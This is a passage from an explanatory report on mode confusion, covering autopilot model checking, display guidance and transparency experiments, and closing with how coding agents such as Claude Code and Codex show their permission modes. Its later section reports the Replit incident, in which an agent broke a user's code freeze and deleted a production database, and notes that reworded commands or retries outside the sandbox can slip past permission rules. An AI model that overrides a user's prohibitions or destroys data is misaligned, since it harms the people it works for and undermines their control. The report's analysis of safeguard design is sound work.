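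A captain had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop. Shortly before the aircraft reached that altitude, the autopilot began levelling off, which also disarmed the setting that would have stopped the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb, with nothing to end it at 5,000 feet. The aircraft passed that altitude at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that adjusting the rate of climb could now cause this was that "ALT" had disappeared from one window of the mode display.

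Rushby's model of the machine recorded only the vertical mode and whether the altitude limit was armed. He also modelled a pilot who expected an armed limit to stay armed until the aircraft reached the altitude or the pilot cancelled it. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s computer.

Rushby learned more when he used the program to test repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had analysed the same incident, had suggested keeping the limit armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby added their change to his model, the program found that pressing "altitude hold" would now cancel the limit, which the imagined pilot would not expect. After he reversed that part of the repair, the program found that a pilot who pressed the altitude button again during the final levelling-off would expect to cancel it, but the aircraft would level off anyway.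 The search found no more errors once Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during that phase.

He also gave the imagined pilot a faulty memory by letting the pilot's belief about the limit flip at any moment. This produced many errors. He then added a light showing whether the limit was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. None of the pilot's actions then led to a surprise. This result depends on the pilot always looking at the light, which real pilots may not do.

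Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, and he offered the method as a supplement to experiments with people. Test pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. He pointed to experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, where searching all of a simplified model generally finds more problems than testing part of the real system. That is a good reason to run the search, but the comparison is less certain to hold here because the model also simplifies a person.

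### Looking for features that invite confusion

Leveson's group also developed a method that does not require guessing what the user believes. The analyst writes a precise specification of the system and searches it for design features that tend to make operators lose track of the mode. Rushby describes the group's list of about 15 such features, which includes indirect mode changes. Leveson and Palmer searched by hand for indirect mode changes in the autopilot from the NASA study and found the automatic change that had surprised the captain.

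The BlueCruise switch at 80 mph would also qualify, since the driver asks for more speed and gets a different mode. Someone still has to decide which features on the list need fixing, because some automatic changes do no harm and designers include others for safety.

*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, including Leveson, 2023) adapts System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to mode confusion and applies it to the autopilot of the Boeing 777. STPA examines how the parts of a system, which can include people, software and organisations, control one another. Bishop and colleagues trace mode confusion to inaccurate mental models that lead operators to take inappropriate actions.

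In a constructed example using BlueCruise, the control action is taking hold of the steering wheel. An analyst using STPA asks when it would be unsafe for the driver to not take the wheel, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to let go too soon. Holding the wheel in hands-free mode is harmless, because the system accepts steering input from the driver. Failing to take the wheel after the car switches modes at 80 mph could be unsafe, because the new mode requires the driver's hands on the wheel.

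The analyst then asks why a reasonable driver would leave her hands off. The driver may never have heard of the switch. She may know about it but not notice her speed while overtaking, or she may see the new icon and not know what it means. She may also assume that nothing has changed because there was no warning.

These causes lead to different requirements. A driver who has not heard of the switch needs someone to tell her about it. A driver who is busy overtaking needs a signal she will notice while watching the road. If drivers rely on warnings, the warning has to come with the switch, not 15 seconds later. A stricter design would not accelerate past 80 mph until it detected the driver's hands. This would remove the mismatch but delay a driver who needed to accelerate out of danger, so the designer would have to compare the two risks.

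The table of joint states shows that a mismatch is possible, and analysts using STPA also look for how it could happen. They may miss some causes, though, whereas a model checker at least covers every sequence in its model.

### Beliefs and numbers that do not fit

The result of comparing two models depends on the assumed user. If the BlueCruise driver knows about the switch at 80 mph, her error state disappears, although the car is the same. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) note that psychologists can find out what an individual pilot believes, but comparing a design with one person's beliefs gives very specific information, and they prefer a generic model. This makes sense for a designer, since a mismatch with a common belief will probably affect many people.

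A generic user model will miss unusual beliefs, but once the machine model exists, trying another user model takes little work. Each wrong prediction that pilots made in Sarter and Woods's simulator study could be turned into a user model. A design may still surprise its operators even if the search finds no errors, because some misunderstandings are harder to express as states and events. A driver can know every mode change and still misunderstand what the system is for, which was the main problem reported in the Gothenburg study. Rushby also acknowledges that his approach cannot detect problems caused by excessive demands on an operator's attention or by difficulty recalling the right mental model.

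The number of states can also grow too large to search. A machine with 30 independent on-off settings has more than a billion combinations, and a quantity such as speed or altitude adds far more. According to Rushby, model checkers routinely handled tens of millions of states when he wrote, and some techniques could handle vastly more. He also reduces the number by leaving out detail. For example, his model of how an aircraft levels off records whether the aircraft is close to the chosen altitude, not its exact height.

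However, leaving detail out of a model can hide a problem. The error in the training manual that Degani and colleagues examined depends on whether the new setting is above or below the altitude where the capture began. A model that recorded only "close" or "not close" could not have revealed it. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* examines an incident on Tarom flight 381, in which an Airbus's automatic speed protection surprised the crew. The paper concludes that model checking alone has difficulty with such systems, and combines model checking with simulation to find problems early in the design. Simulation can represent changing quantities such as speed more fully than model checking can, but it covers only the cases that someone runs.

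### When part of the system is learned

Software that recognises vehicles in a camera image, or the language model inside an AI agent, may have no complete list of meaningful states. Its developers trained it on examples rather than writing a rule for each situation, so an analyst cannot list everything it might do and compare the list with what users expect.

The modes and permissions around a learned system are usually ordinary software, though, and an analyst can model those. As Rushby pointed out about autopilots, an analyst studying mode confusion needs to model the changes between modes, but not the details of what the machine does within each one.

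Suppose an AI agent asks before it deletes a file, and the prompt includes an "always allow" option. Choosing it turns off the prompt for the rest of the session, but the user thinks it applies only to the current task. When the next task begins, the user expects to be asked again, but the agent can delete files without asking. This is the same kind of error state as the one in BlueCruise, and an analyst can find it without modeling how the agent decides what to delete.

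The analyst can assume that the agent might attempt any action at any time. Rushby's model similarly allowed events in orders that are physically impossible for an aircraft. Such broad assumptions can produce false alarms, but if a search finds no way for the agent to delete a file when the user expects to be asked first, that result holds whatever the agent tries to do.

This holds only if software outside the learned system enforces the permission and the model includes every way the agent could delete a file. If the only restriction is a written instruction not to delete anything, the analyst cannot treat it as a fixed rule, because the agent might not follow it.

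## What should a display show, and does showing more help?

In Rushby's computer model, a light showing whether the altitude limit was armed prevented every surprise that the pilot's own actions could cause, provided the pilot looked at it before each action. Real operators look less often, and may see only a code of a few letters whose meaning they have to remember. Regulators have drawn up guidance on what automation displays should contain. Researchers have found that operators usually supervise better when they can see more, but that some additions to displays made them supervise worse.

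### What the guidance asks for

*Automation*, a chapter in the 2003 edition of the FAA's human factors standard, states that an automated system should at least keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, of any failure or degradation, and of any potentially unsafe mode the user has selected.

For an autopilot in a descent, the mode might be vertical speed, and the intent might be to reach 5,000 feet and level off. The function is the part of the flying it handles, perhaps the aircraft's pitch but not its engines. The output is what it is doing with the controls. An operator can know one of these without knowing another. The captain at Nagoya knew the mode, but he also needed to know the output, the movement of the stabiliser.

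The FAA's minimum covers unsafe modes only if the user selects them by hand, which leaves out the automatic mode changes that surprised many pilots. Elsewhere in the chapter, the FAA goes further and says a system should either prevent the use of potentially unsafe modes or alert the user to them, and should warn of hazardous interactions between modes. Designers should also minimize the number of modes.

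The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020) give more detailed criteria to staff who review control rooms, though a design that departs from them may still be acceptable. Under the guidelines, the current mode should be highly conspicuous. When the mode changes, the display should explain how the automation will now behave, what this means for the plant and what the operator must now do. If the change is automatic, the operator should be notified before it happens and again when it does, with enough time in between to adjust. If the change could have serious consequences, the system should also require the operator to verify it.

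A car that met these criteria would tell a driver approaching 80 mph in BlueCruise that hands-free mode was about to end, and would also change the icon afterwards. Under the same criteria, the helmsman on the McCain would have had to verify that steering control was leaving his station.

The NRC also wants displays to show both the automation and the equipment it controls. Its example is a leaking tank that an automatic system keeps topping up. The level stays correct as long as the pump can keep up, so an operator who sees only the level can't tell that the tank is leaking. Bainbridge made the same point about automation hiding a developing fault. A display that also showed how hard the pump was working would reveal the leak much earlier.

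The guidelines also list the automation's reliability in the current situation, perhaps shown as a green, yellow or red code. This works if the system can measure whether conditions match those it was designed for. It would have done little to help the BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia, whose car detected the stopped vehicle only at the last moment. A code based on speed and darkness could have turned yellow much earlier, but it would also have been yellow on every fast drive at night.

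Some of these criteria conflict. The mode has to be conspicuous, but messages should not disrupt the operator's work unless they are important. The NRC deals with this partly by arranging information in layers, with the overall status visible at a glance and the details available in one more step, but the designer still has to decide what belongs in the top layer.

There is less research behind the guidance than its detail suggests. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) describe developing an earlier version of the nuclear criteria from existing standards, handbooks and experiments. Many of the experiments tested students on fairly simple tasks at desktop computers. O'Hara and colleagues also found much less research on how to design displays for automation than on subjects such as trust, and the display research dealt with very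 general features. The criteria are sensible, but for most of them nobody seems to have compared a control room that meets the criterion with one that does not.

### Adding reasons and predictions

The guidance above is mainly about configuration. For systems that also make plans and recommendations, the best-known scheme is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. It sets out what a system would have to show to support each of the three levels of situation awareness described earlier (perceiving, understanding and projecting). Each level of display also includes the information from the levels below it.

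Suppose a ship's route-planning software recommends a detour around a storm. The officer on watch might see the following messages.

| Level | What it covers | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current actions and plans | "Proposed: turn to 240° at 14:20 and pass south of the storm." |
| 2 | Reasons | "The present course meets waves of 6 metres. The limit for this cargo is 4 metres." |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and uncertainty | "Arrival about three hours late. Waves on the new course should stay below 4 metres, but the forecast is nine hours old." |

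If the officer sees only the first message, she can either accept the detour or work out the whole problem again. The second message lets her catch a mistake about the cargo, and the third gives her a reason to get a newer forecast before deciding.

However, the officer cannot tell from any of the messages whether the ship will turn by itself at 14:20 or wait for her to accept. A designer could include this at the first level, since it is part of the current plan, but could also fill in all three levels and forget it. The officer would then understand the recommendation well but not know who was about to steer. A line such as "Autopilot will not turn until you accept" would make this clear, and she needs that information more urgently than the age of the forecast.

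### Experiments that showed operators more

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, each block at a different level of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of information from outside the agent, such as the commander's intentions.

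Participants made better use of the agent's advice as transparency increased, and they did not take longer or report a higher workload. But the task suited this approach, because participants had information the agent had not used and could compare that information with the agent's reasons. An operator with no information beyond what the system has is less likely to catch its mistakes, however much of its reasoning the display shows.

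In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues found that the benefits of showing more can also reverse. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and communicating with their command. An agent suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. One group saw no reasons for the suggestions, a second saw reasons, and a third saw still more about the agent's reasoning. The second group made better decisions than the first and was less likely to accept bad advice. In the third group, performance fell and uncritical acceptance rose again.

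A third experiment separates the benefits from the drawbacks more clearly. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) studied people working with an AI system that recommended mission trajectories. Showing them the information behind a recommendation, and involving them in gathering it, raised their workload, but it also made them less likely to rely too heavily on the AI, and the team did better when the AI was unreliable. Having people interact more with the suggested solution worked less well. When the AI was always right, it raised their workload, lowered their trust in the AI and left them and the AI with a poorer shared picture of the situation.

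Transparency of this kind takes effort from the operator every time a recommendation appears, but helps only when the recommendation is wrong. It is worth that effort when the system often errs or when a single error would be disastrous. For a reliable system giving minor advice, the same display may do more harm than good.

The expected benefits do not always appear. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) compared two models of how large groups of robots make decisions and two displays for the people supervising them, one showing individual robots and the other the group as a whole. The results did not support the prediction that one combination would give operators significantly better situation awareness and a lower workload. The accuracy of operators' answers depended on the model and on which level of awareness the question tested, and some kinds of workload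 were lower with one model and some with the other. People with more computer knowledge understood the robots' behaviour better, so a display that works for the engineers who built it may not work for its eventual users.

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) systematically reviewed 17 controlled experiments on transparency. They found that transparency tended to help people who were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it, without adding to their workload. The results varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had built the extra information into the existing display. These experiments support a general preference for transparency, but they are too few, and their tasks and measures too varied, to show how much of it a particular operator needs.

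### Plain words in place of mode codes

Most operators of older automation need to know what the machine is doing; they have no recommendations to judge. The display may not show the machine's behaviour in terms they can use. On the MD-11 airliner, the display showed a descent as two codes, one for how the autopilot controlled speed and one for how it controlled altitude. "PITCH" with "IDLE" meant the engines were idling and the autopilot was holding the speed by raising or lowering the nose. The same pair appeared for more than three different behaviours.

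Two of these behaviours call for different responses from the pilot. If air traffic control keeps the aircraft high too long, the autopilot speeds up in the descent to get back to its planned path, and may miss an altitude restriction on the way. If the planned path is too steep, the autopilot keeps to a lower speed until the path flattens out. The codes were identical in both cases, and only the target speed differed.

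In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998) replaced the codes with names for the behaviour, so that the first case read "LATE DESCENT" and the second "DESCENT OVERSPEED". They tested the new display with 27 MD-11 pilots in three groups. One group flew with the existing display and no extra training. Another flew with the existing display after one and a half to two hours of laptop training the night before. The third had the same training, illustrated with the new labels, and flew with the new display.

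Each pilot flew from Portland to Seattle in a simulator, which the researchers stopped at eight points. At each stop, the pilots said what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next, and used sliding strips to set up the mode display they expected to see next. On this prediction task, the untrained group scored 79 per cent, the trained group 86 per cent and the group with the new display 91 per cent. The group with the new display did significantly better than either other group, but the gain from training alone could have been due to chance.

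The scores are not quite comparable, because the groups had to predict different displays. Pilots with the new display chose one behaviour name, which counted twice, while the others chose two codes. All the groups took the same written quiz. On questions about the current situation, they scored 65, 70 and 80 per cent, in the same order, but the researchers left the displays on, so the third group could read the behaviour from the screen. Displays are meant to provide this information, but the higher score does not show that the third group understood the automation better. That group also did better than the untrained group on quiz questions about what would happen next, which they could not simply answer from the screen.

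The pilots with the new display had the least experience on the MD-11, averaging 604 hours compared with 1,672 in the untrained group, so their better scores are unlikely to come from greater familiarity with the aircraft. But no group used the new display without training, so Feary and colleagues could not measure the effect of the display alone. Even so, some labels need explaining. A pilot who has never heard of a "late descent" will see that the aircraft is doing something unusual, but may not know that it is about to speed up.

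This was a promising result in 1998, but according to Mumaw, in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, the newest airliners still use much the same interfaces as before. He writes that a handful of redesigned displays reduced pilots' confusion, and he blames economics for the lack of change. A new display adds training costs, risks trouble with certification, and can make an aircraft different enough from its predecessor that pilots need a separate qualification. The same kind of pressure led Boeing to promise Southwest a discount if the 737 MAX required simulator training.

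Mumaw proposes an additional screen that airlines could fit to existing aircraft. His "interpreter" would show in simple graphics what the autopilot is doing and what it will do next, without changing the official mode display. This avoids some of the commercial obstacles, but it also gives pilots another display to monitor, when they already miss changes on the ones they have.

### Announcing a change by sight, sound or touch

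It is hard to add anything useful to a crowded display in other fields as well as aviation. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 papers and found that mode displays were often too simple for the systems they described. Many were first designed for machines with fewer modes and had not been expanded as the machines gained more. But designers had good reason to hesitate before adding detail, because it can easily overload the operator.

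Text on a screen was the most common way to show a mode in cars and aircraft, followed by symbols. Text and symbols can be specific, and they stay visible, so an operator can check them later. However, the operator has to look at them. Even flashing or brightly coloured signals do not reliably get the operator to look, and making one signal more conspicuous can have adverse effects.

Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but it competes with noise and other alarms. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues cite work in which pilots rejected sound as the main way of conveying modes. They also cite a driving study in which even a sound combined with a symbol on the instrument panel did not convey the mode well enough.

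A vibrating seat or steering wheel lets drivers keep their eyes on the road. According to the review, touch signals are effective but imprecise, and tend to become annoying. In one study it covers, signals through the steering wheel made drivers respond worse. The effect may depend heavily on the signal, since the motorised wheel that Griffiths and Gillespie tested helped drivers follow a lane.

These findings seem to conflict with the takeover experiments, in which drivers responded faster to requests they could hear or feel. But those experiments measured how soon drivers acted, and the drivers only had to take the wheel. Someone who feels a buzz when the car leaves hands-free mode still has to find out what has changed. A reasonable design uses sound or touch to draw attention to an urgent change and keeps in view a written message stating the new mode and the operator's duty, such as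 "Keep hands on wheel". The studies behind this advice used different machines, signals and tasks, so it is a judgement based on scattered results rather than a direct comparison.

### The dispute about showing more

Advocates of fuller displays argue that operators need to see a system's goals, progress and limits to supervise it, notice problems early and take over competently. FAA guidance and nuclear guidance both reflect this view, and the experiments with Mercado's vehicles and the MD-11 display support it.

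Sceptics have three objections, and the evidence for them differs in quality. One objection is that more information adds to the operator's workload, but experimental results are mixed. The trajectory study found a higher workload, while Mercado and colleagues did not. Van de Merwe's review suggests this may be because information takes less effort to use when it appears in the display the operator is already using.

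Laboratory experiments are less suited to testing whether operators will ignore the extra information, because participants know they are being watched and are new to the system. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues reviewed 103 papers and found only one long-term study of mode awareness in everyday use, a six-month study of Tesla drivers. Most of the others took place in simulators or laboratories. An officer may read the reasons for her first ten detours carefully but ignore them by the hundredth, and an experiment lasting an afternoon cannot detect that change.

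The third objection is that a fluent explanation makes people trust a system more than it deserves. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose with transparency even though the agent was wrong equally often in every block. Participants also became better at rejecting bad plans, so the extra trust did no visible harm. In Wright's convoy experiment, however, the group that saw the most reasoning accepted bad advice more readily than the group that saw less. A study that measures only whether people trust or like a more transparent system is therefore weak evidence that they supervise it better. Studies also need to include cases where the system is wrong and count how often people notice.

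The sceptics are right that the amount of information is a poor measure of a display. The MD-11 label replaced two codes with one phrase, which gave pilots less to read and let them predict more of what the system would do. Degani and colleagues' rule for the minimum display also supports this view, because it calls for showing the differences that change what the operator should do. A designer can apply the rule by naming, for each proposed item, the action that would change if the operator saw it. The age of the storm forecast passes this test, because an officer who sees it may fetch a newer one. A list of the weather models that the software used probably fails, and can go in a lower layer of the display, available on request.

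### Remove the mode, block the change, announce it or train for it

A display is the wrong remedy for many of the surprises that automation causes. Feary and colleagues cite an analysis by Vakil and colleagues of 184 pilot reports from 1990 to 1994 in which the automation had surprised the crew. Mistakes in entering the flight plan played a part in 46 per cent of the reports. In 20 per cent, the crew failed to detect or anticipate a mode change, and in 18 per cent they did not know enough about the automation. About 30 per cent of the reports fell into more than one category. Pilots choose what to report, so these figures do not give the true frequency of each problem, but they suggest that even a perfect announcement of every mode change would not prevent most surprises.

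Mauro similarly argues in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that no single remedy can work for both surprises caused by a wrong mental model and those caused by missing information about the system's present state. Two other remedies change the machine, so they depend much less on what the operator knows.

Removing a mode, where possible, helps most because operators no longer have to remember it. If pressing the accelerator had cancelled Degani's cruise control, as braking did, the hidden state that surprised him would not have existed, but he would have had to press "resume" after every overtaking manoeuvre. A manufacturer could likewise sell a car with Level 2 or Level 3 automation but not both, so that drivers would not have to keep track of two sets of duties. Some modes are worth keeping, though, such as the McCain's backup manual mode for emergencies.

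Designers can also overestimate how many modes they have removed. Merging several behaviours under one label, as with the MD-11's "PITCH" and "IDLE", makes a system look simpler but leaves the operator with just as many behaviours to predict. Designers remove a mode only when they remove the difference in behaviour.

Blocking an unsafe change suits a mode that has to exist but should rarely begin in certain conditions. The two-person check on the McCain blocked accidental transfers of steering until the captain chose a mode that lacked the check. Blocking needs a condition that the machine can measure. It can also do harm if the designer has misjudged which change is unsafe, as on the A310 at Moscow, where the pilot could not disconnect the autopilot by pushing the control column. The FAA says that automation should not block a user's actions without a way to override it, unless the user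 has no time to decide. Rushby's first two attempts to repair the altitude autopilot each created a new surprise, so a designer who adds a block has to run the search for surprises again.

Announcing a change is the right remedy when the change is legitimate and the operator has something to do in response and time to do it. It works poorly as the last defence against a fast or dangerous mistake, because operators may notice too late, as most of the pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's study did. Requiring the operator to confirm a change makes it harder to miss, but people can learn to confirm without reading. This problem is especially serious with AI agents' approval prompts.

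Operators also need to be told when an expected change does not happen. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Aviation Today's *reducing mode errors through design* (2005) explains that the autopilot would switch from holding a heading to following the programmed route only when the aircraft was within 7.5 miles of that route, and it never came that close. The crew had selected the right mode and probably did not realise that it had never taken effect. Under the NRC's criteria, the display should show which conditions must still be met before the automation starts, and operators should get an alert if it fails to start when it should have.

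Training is necessary for anything an operator must know in advance, such as how to get out of approach mode or which switches stop a runaway stabiliser. But it is a weak substitute for a simpler design. Aviation Today reports that a study by NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado found 289 rules governing the changes between the MD-11's vertical modes. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them. Documenting the rest would have helped, but a pilot could hardly be expected to recall the right rule during a busy descent. In Feary's experiment, even pilots who had studied the subject the night before did worse than those who also had a clearer display.

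For most hazards, then, the remedies to try are, in order, removing the mode, blocking the change, announcing it, and training operators for what remains. The NRC's nuclear guidelines recommend a very similar order for workstation furniture that could trap a finger, with eliminating the hazard first, then guarding against it, and only then providing labels and instructions. This is only an analogy, since a mode, unlike a pinch point, usually does something useful.

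Experiments have not established this ranking. They have mostly tested announcements and training, because changing a display in a simulator is far easier than redesigning an autopilot. The case for removing and blocking rests on accident investigations, on searches like Rushby's, and on both methods still working when the operator is tired, distracted or new to the machine. That case is strong where a mistake can kill within seconds, but much weaker where mistakes take effect slowly and can be reversed. In those settings, a clear display may be all that a useful mode needs.

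## How do AI agents show what they are allowed to do?

A coding agent is an AI agent that works on a software project for its user. It reads and edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the user's account can do. A programmer can reverse most bad edits, but not a command that deletes a live database or publishes a password. Makers of these agents therefore let the user choose a permission mode, and they show the active mode on screen. However, the mode is only one of several layers that determine what the agent can do.

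### One command, five layers

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Its documentation, published in November 2026, is detailed enough for a reader to follow a single command through the layers. Suppose a user does not want the agent to upload its changes to the project's shared repository ("push").

The permission mode determines whether the agent has to ask the user before acting. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before a push. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the command in the user's place. By default, the classifier lets the agent push to nearly any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one.

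A permission rule can allow a particular command, deny it, or make the agent ask every time. A rule that denies pushing holds in every mode, even the one that skips almost all other checks. But the rule matches the command as written, so it can miss the same command written differently. An add-on the user has installed can also approve some of the actions the rule would block.

The sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs. The operating system enforces these limits however the command is worded. Commands in the sandbox have no network access by default, which would stop a push. But unless the user chooses a stricter setting, the agent can retry a command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt.

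Organisation settings let administrators choose the mode in which sessions start, or remove the less restrictive modes for all their developers.

The remaining layer is the model's own behaviour. If the user types "don't push", the model may well comply, but the message alone does not prevent it from pushing.

Software enforces the mode, the rules, the sandbox and the organisation's settings, while the typed message is only a request. Auto mode makes this distinction less clear, because software enforces the classifier's verdicts but a language model makes them. The classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block pushes until the user lifts the restriction, so the message has more effect than it would with the agent alone. However, Claude Code does not store the message as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation at every check, and the message may disappear when Claude Code condenses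 a long conversation to save space. The status bar reads "auto mode on" both before and after the conversation is condensed. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule.

### A freeze that existed in words

In July 2025, a company founder told a coding agent made by Replit to make no changes. The agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted the company's live production database. It then reported, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze." Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, include this among 695 incidents they collected from public records. They conclude that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions and can still violate it.

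The case supports that conclusion, although the account is second-hand and rests on press reports and the founder's own statements. The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it broke the freeze, because a language model produces such a message in the same way as any other text. An enforced limit, such as a read-only database login, would have prevented the deletion whatever the cause.

"Freeze" also sounds like a state that a system enters. A user whose agent acknowledges a freeze could easily believe that a protected mode is now active when no such mode exists, which would be a form of mode confusion. A label naming the real mode might not correct this belief. The user would need to see which restrictions software is enforcing.

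### What the status bar shows

Claude Code's status bar names the active mode and puts a symbol in front of it.

| Label | Symbol | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| "manual mode on" | Pause, in grey | Must ask before most edits, commands and network access |
| "accept edits on" | Double arrow | Edits files in the project folder without asking, and runs common file commands there |
| "plan mode on" | Pause | Reads files and proposes a plan; the rules for commands vary |
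| "auto mode on" | Double arrow | Acts without routine prompts, while the classifier reviews most commands |
| "don't ask on" | Double arrow | Takes only actions that need no approval or already have it; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| "bypass permissions on" | Double arrow | Runs nearly everything immediately, without a check |

With this, the user doesn't have to remember which button they last pressed, as drivers did with Degani's cruise control. But some of the labels describe the agent's behaviour poorly. In "accept edits" mode, the agent can also delete files in the project folder without asking, because the file commands allowed in that mode include deletion.

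"Don't ask" and "bypass permissions" modes share a symbol, but Claude Code refuses unapproved actions in the first and runs them in the second. The name "don't ask" could also mislead users, because clicking "don't ask again" on an approval prompt lets the agent go ahead in future. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) counts users who have clicked it among those who loosened their checks. Someone who learned the phrase from the prompt could expect "don't ask" mode to permit everything. The mistake should be rare, since users have to choose this mode when they start a session, and fairly harmless, because the agent does less than they expected.

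### One key with two effects

Each press of Shift+Tab switches the agent to the next mode in a cycle: Manual, accept edits, plan and, where available, auto. When the agent finishes a plan, it shows it to the user and asks for approval. Pressing Shift+Tab at that prompt instead approves the plan, and the agent leaves plan mode and starts editing. A user who wants to leave plan mode without approving the plan has to press Esc first.

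The user does not choose when the prompt appears. A user who means to leave plan mode with Shift+Tab may press it just after the plan arrives, and so approve a plan they haven't read. The captain in the incident Rushby modelled had a similar timing problem.

The number of presses it takes to reach a mode also varies. Starting from Manual, the third press normally selects auto mode. If the user enabled bypass mode at startup, it comes before auto in the cycle, so the third press selects bypass and the fourth selects auto. If neither mode is available, the third press returns to Manual. A programmer who has learned to press three times without looking could therefore get a session with almost no checks instead of one that the classifier reviews. The status bar would show the difference, but people stop looking at a display once an action becomes a habit.

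### One name with several sets of rules

The name "plan mode" suggests that the agent will not change anything yet. This is usually true of edits, which Claude Code blocks until the user approves the plan. If auto mode is available, its classifier normally reviews shell commands. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any shell command outside a built-in set of read-only commands.

In a terminal session where bypass mode is available, neither check applies, and edits are no longer blocked. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit, the edit goes through. This happens even if the user has never entered bypass mode. One launch option makes the mode available by adding it to the Shift+Tab cycle without switching it on. The label still reads "plan mode on". In the chat panel of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the same option leaves the blocks in place.

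Anthropic documents this exception, and a few safeguards remain, including prompts before commands that would delete critical folders. The first time users enable bypass mode, they also see a warning and a request to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. They could still reasonably assume that the warning applies only once they enter bypass mode.

A session can also start in a different mode from the one the user set. Claude Code starts in Manual if the settings select auto but auto is unavailable, which can happen because the organisation has turned it off, the user has picked an older model that does not support it, or Anthropic has temporarily disabled it. Auto mode also pauses during a session if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, and the agent goes back to asking for approval. A user who doesn't notice the change mostly loses time.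 For example, a developer who leaves a long task running overnight may find the agent still waiting at its first prompt.

The opposite mistake, thinking a session is more restricted than it is, could do more damage. A project's settings file overrides the user's personal one, so someone who prefers Manual could open a colleague's project and have the session start in "accept edits". Anthropic has limited this risk by ignoring project files that would start a session in auto or bypass mode.

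Configuration files call Manual mode "default", a name that is outdated because most interactive sessions now start in Auto mode by default. A user who sets the default mode to "default" therefore gets Manual. The name still fits runs started by scripts, which do begin in Manual. Anthropic now also accepts "manual" as the value, which helps people writing a configuration file but not those reading an old one.

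Manual can even be less strict than auto mode for some commands. Suppose a user has a rule allowing any command that begins with "python". A Python program can do almost anything, so Claude Code ignores such broad rules in auto mode and sends the commands to the classifier. When the user switches to Manual, the rule applies again, and the agent can run Python programs without a prompt or a review while the grey pause symbol is showing. Anthropic reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that many of these rules were this broad.

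Anthropic has reduced some of these risks. The status bar changes with every key press, and the options on the plan prompt name the mode that will follow, with "BYPASS PERMISSIONS" in capitals. If the user changes mode while the classifier is checking an action, and the new mode would not have sent that action to the classifier, Claude Code discards the verdict and either asks the user or refuses the action. Nobody appears to have published a study measuring how often people make mistakes with Shift+Tab, plan mode or the value "default". Like state-machine analysis, documentation can show where such errors are possible but not how often they occur.

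### Codex: reach and approval as separate settings

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for its sandbox mode and its approval policy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it has to ask. A single mode name can hide this distinction. If the approval policy is "never", Codex never asks, but an operator can't tell from that policy alone what Codex can do. With a read-only sandbox, it can only read, while with full access it can change any file and use the network.

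Codex's starting mode depends on the folder. If the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of its files, Codex recommends a preset called Auto, which lets it edit files and run commands within the workspace but makes it ask before going outside the workspace or using the network. In other folders it recommends read-only. This is sensible because version control makes bad edits easier to undo, but it means Codex can behave differently from one folder to another. The command "/permissions" changes the mode, and "/status" lists the folders that count as the workspace.

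"Auto" means different things in Codex and Claude Code. In Codex's Auto preset, requests to go beyond the workspace normally go to the user, while in Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews most commands. The closest equivalent in Codex is a setting called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this setting changes only who reviews a request, and the sandbox and its limits stay the same. A developer who uses both agents has to remember which product's "auto" setting normally leaves these decisions to the user.

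OpenAI's newer permissions page, also published in Chinese as *权限*, describes the "Ask for approval" mode unusually clearly by listing its sandbox ("workspace-write"), approval policy ("on-request") and reviewer ("user"). Showing these three details beside the chat box would give users much of the information that a one-word label omits. In the desktop app, users have to enable the less restrictive modes in the settings before they can choose them. Enabling a mode adds it to the menu but does not select it or alter existing chats, so users do not change modes indirectly by enabling one. However, the menu and the settings use different names for automatic review.

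### Copilot: one product, two autopilots

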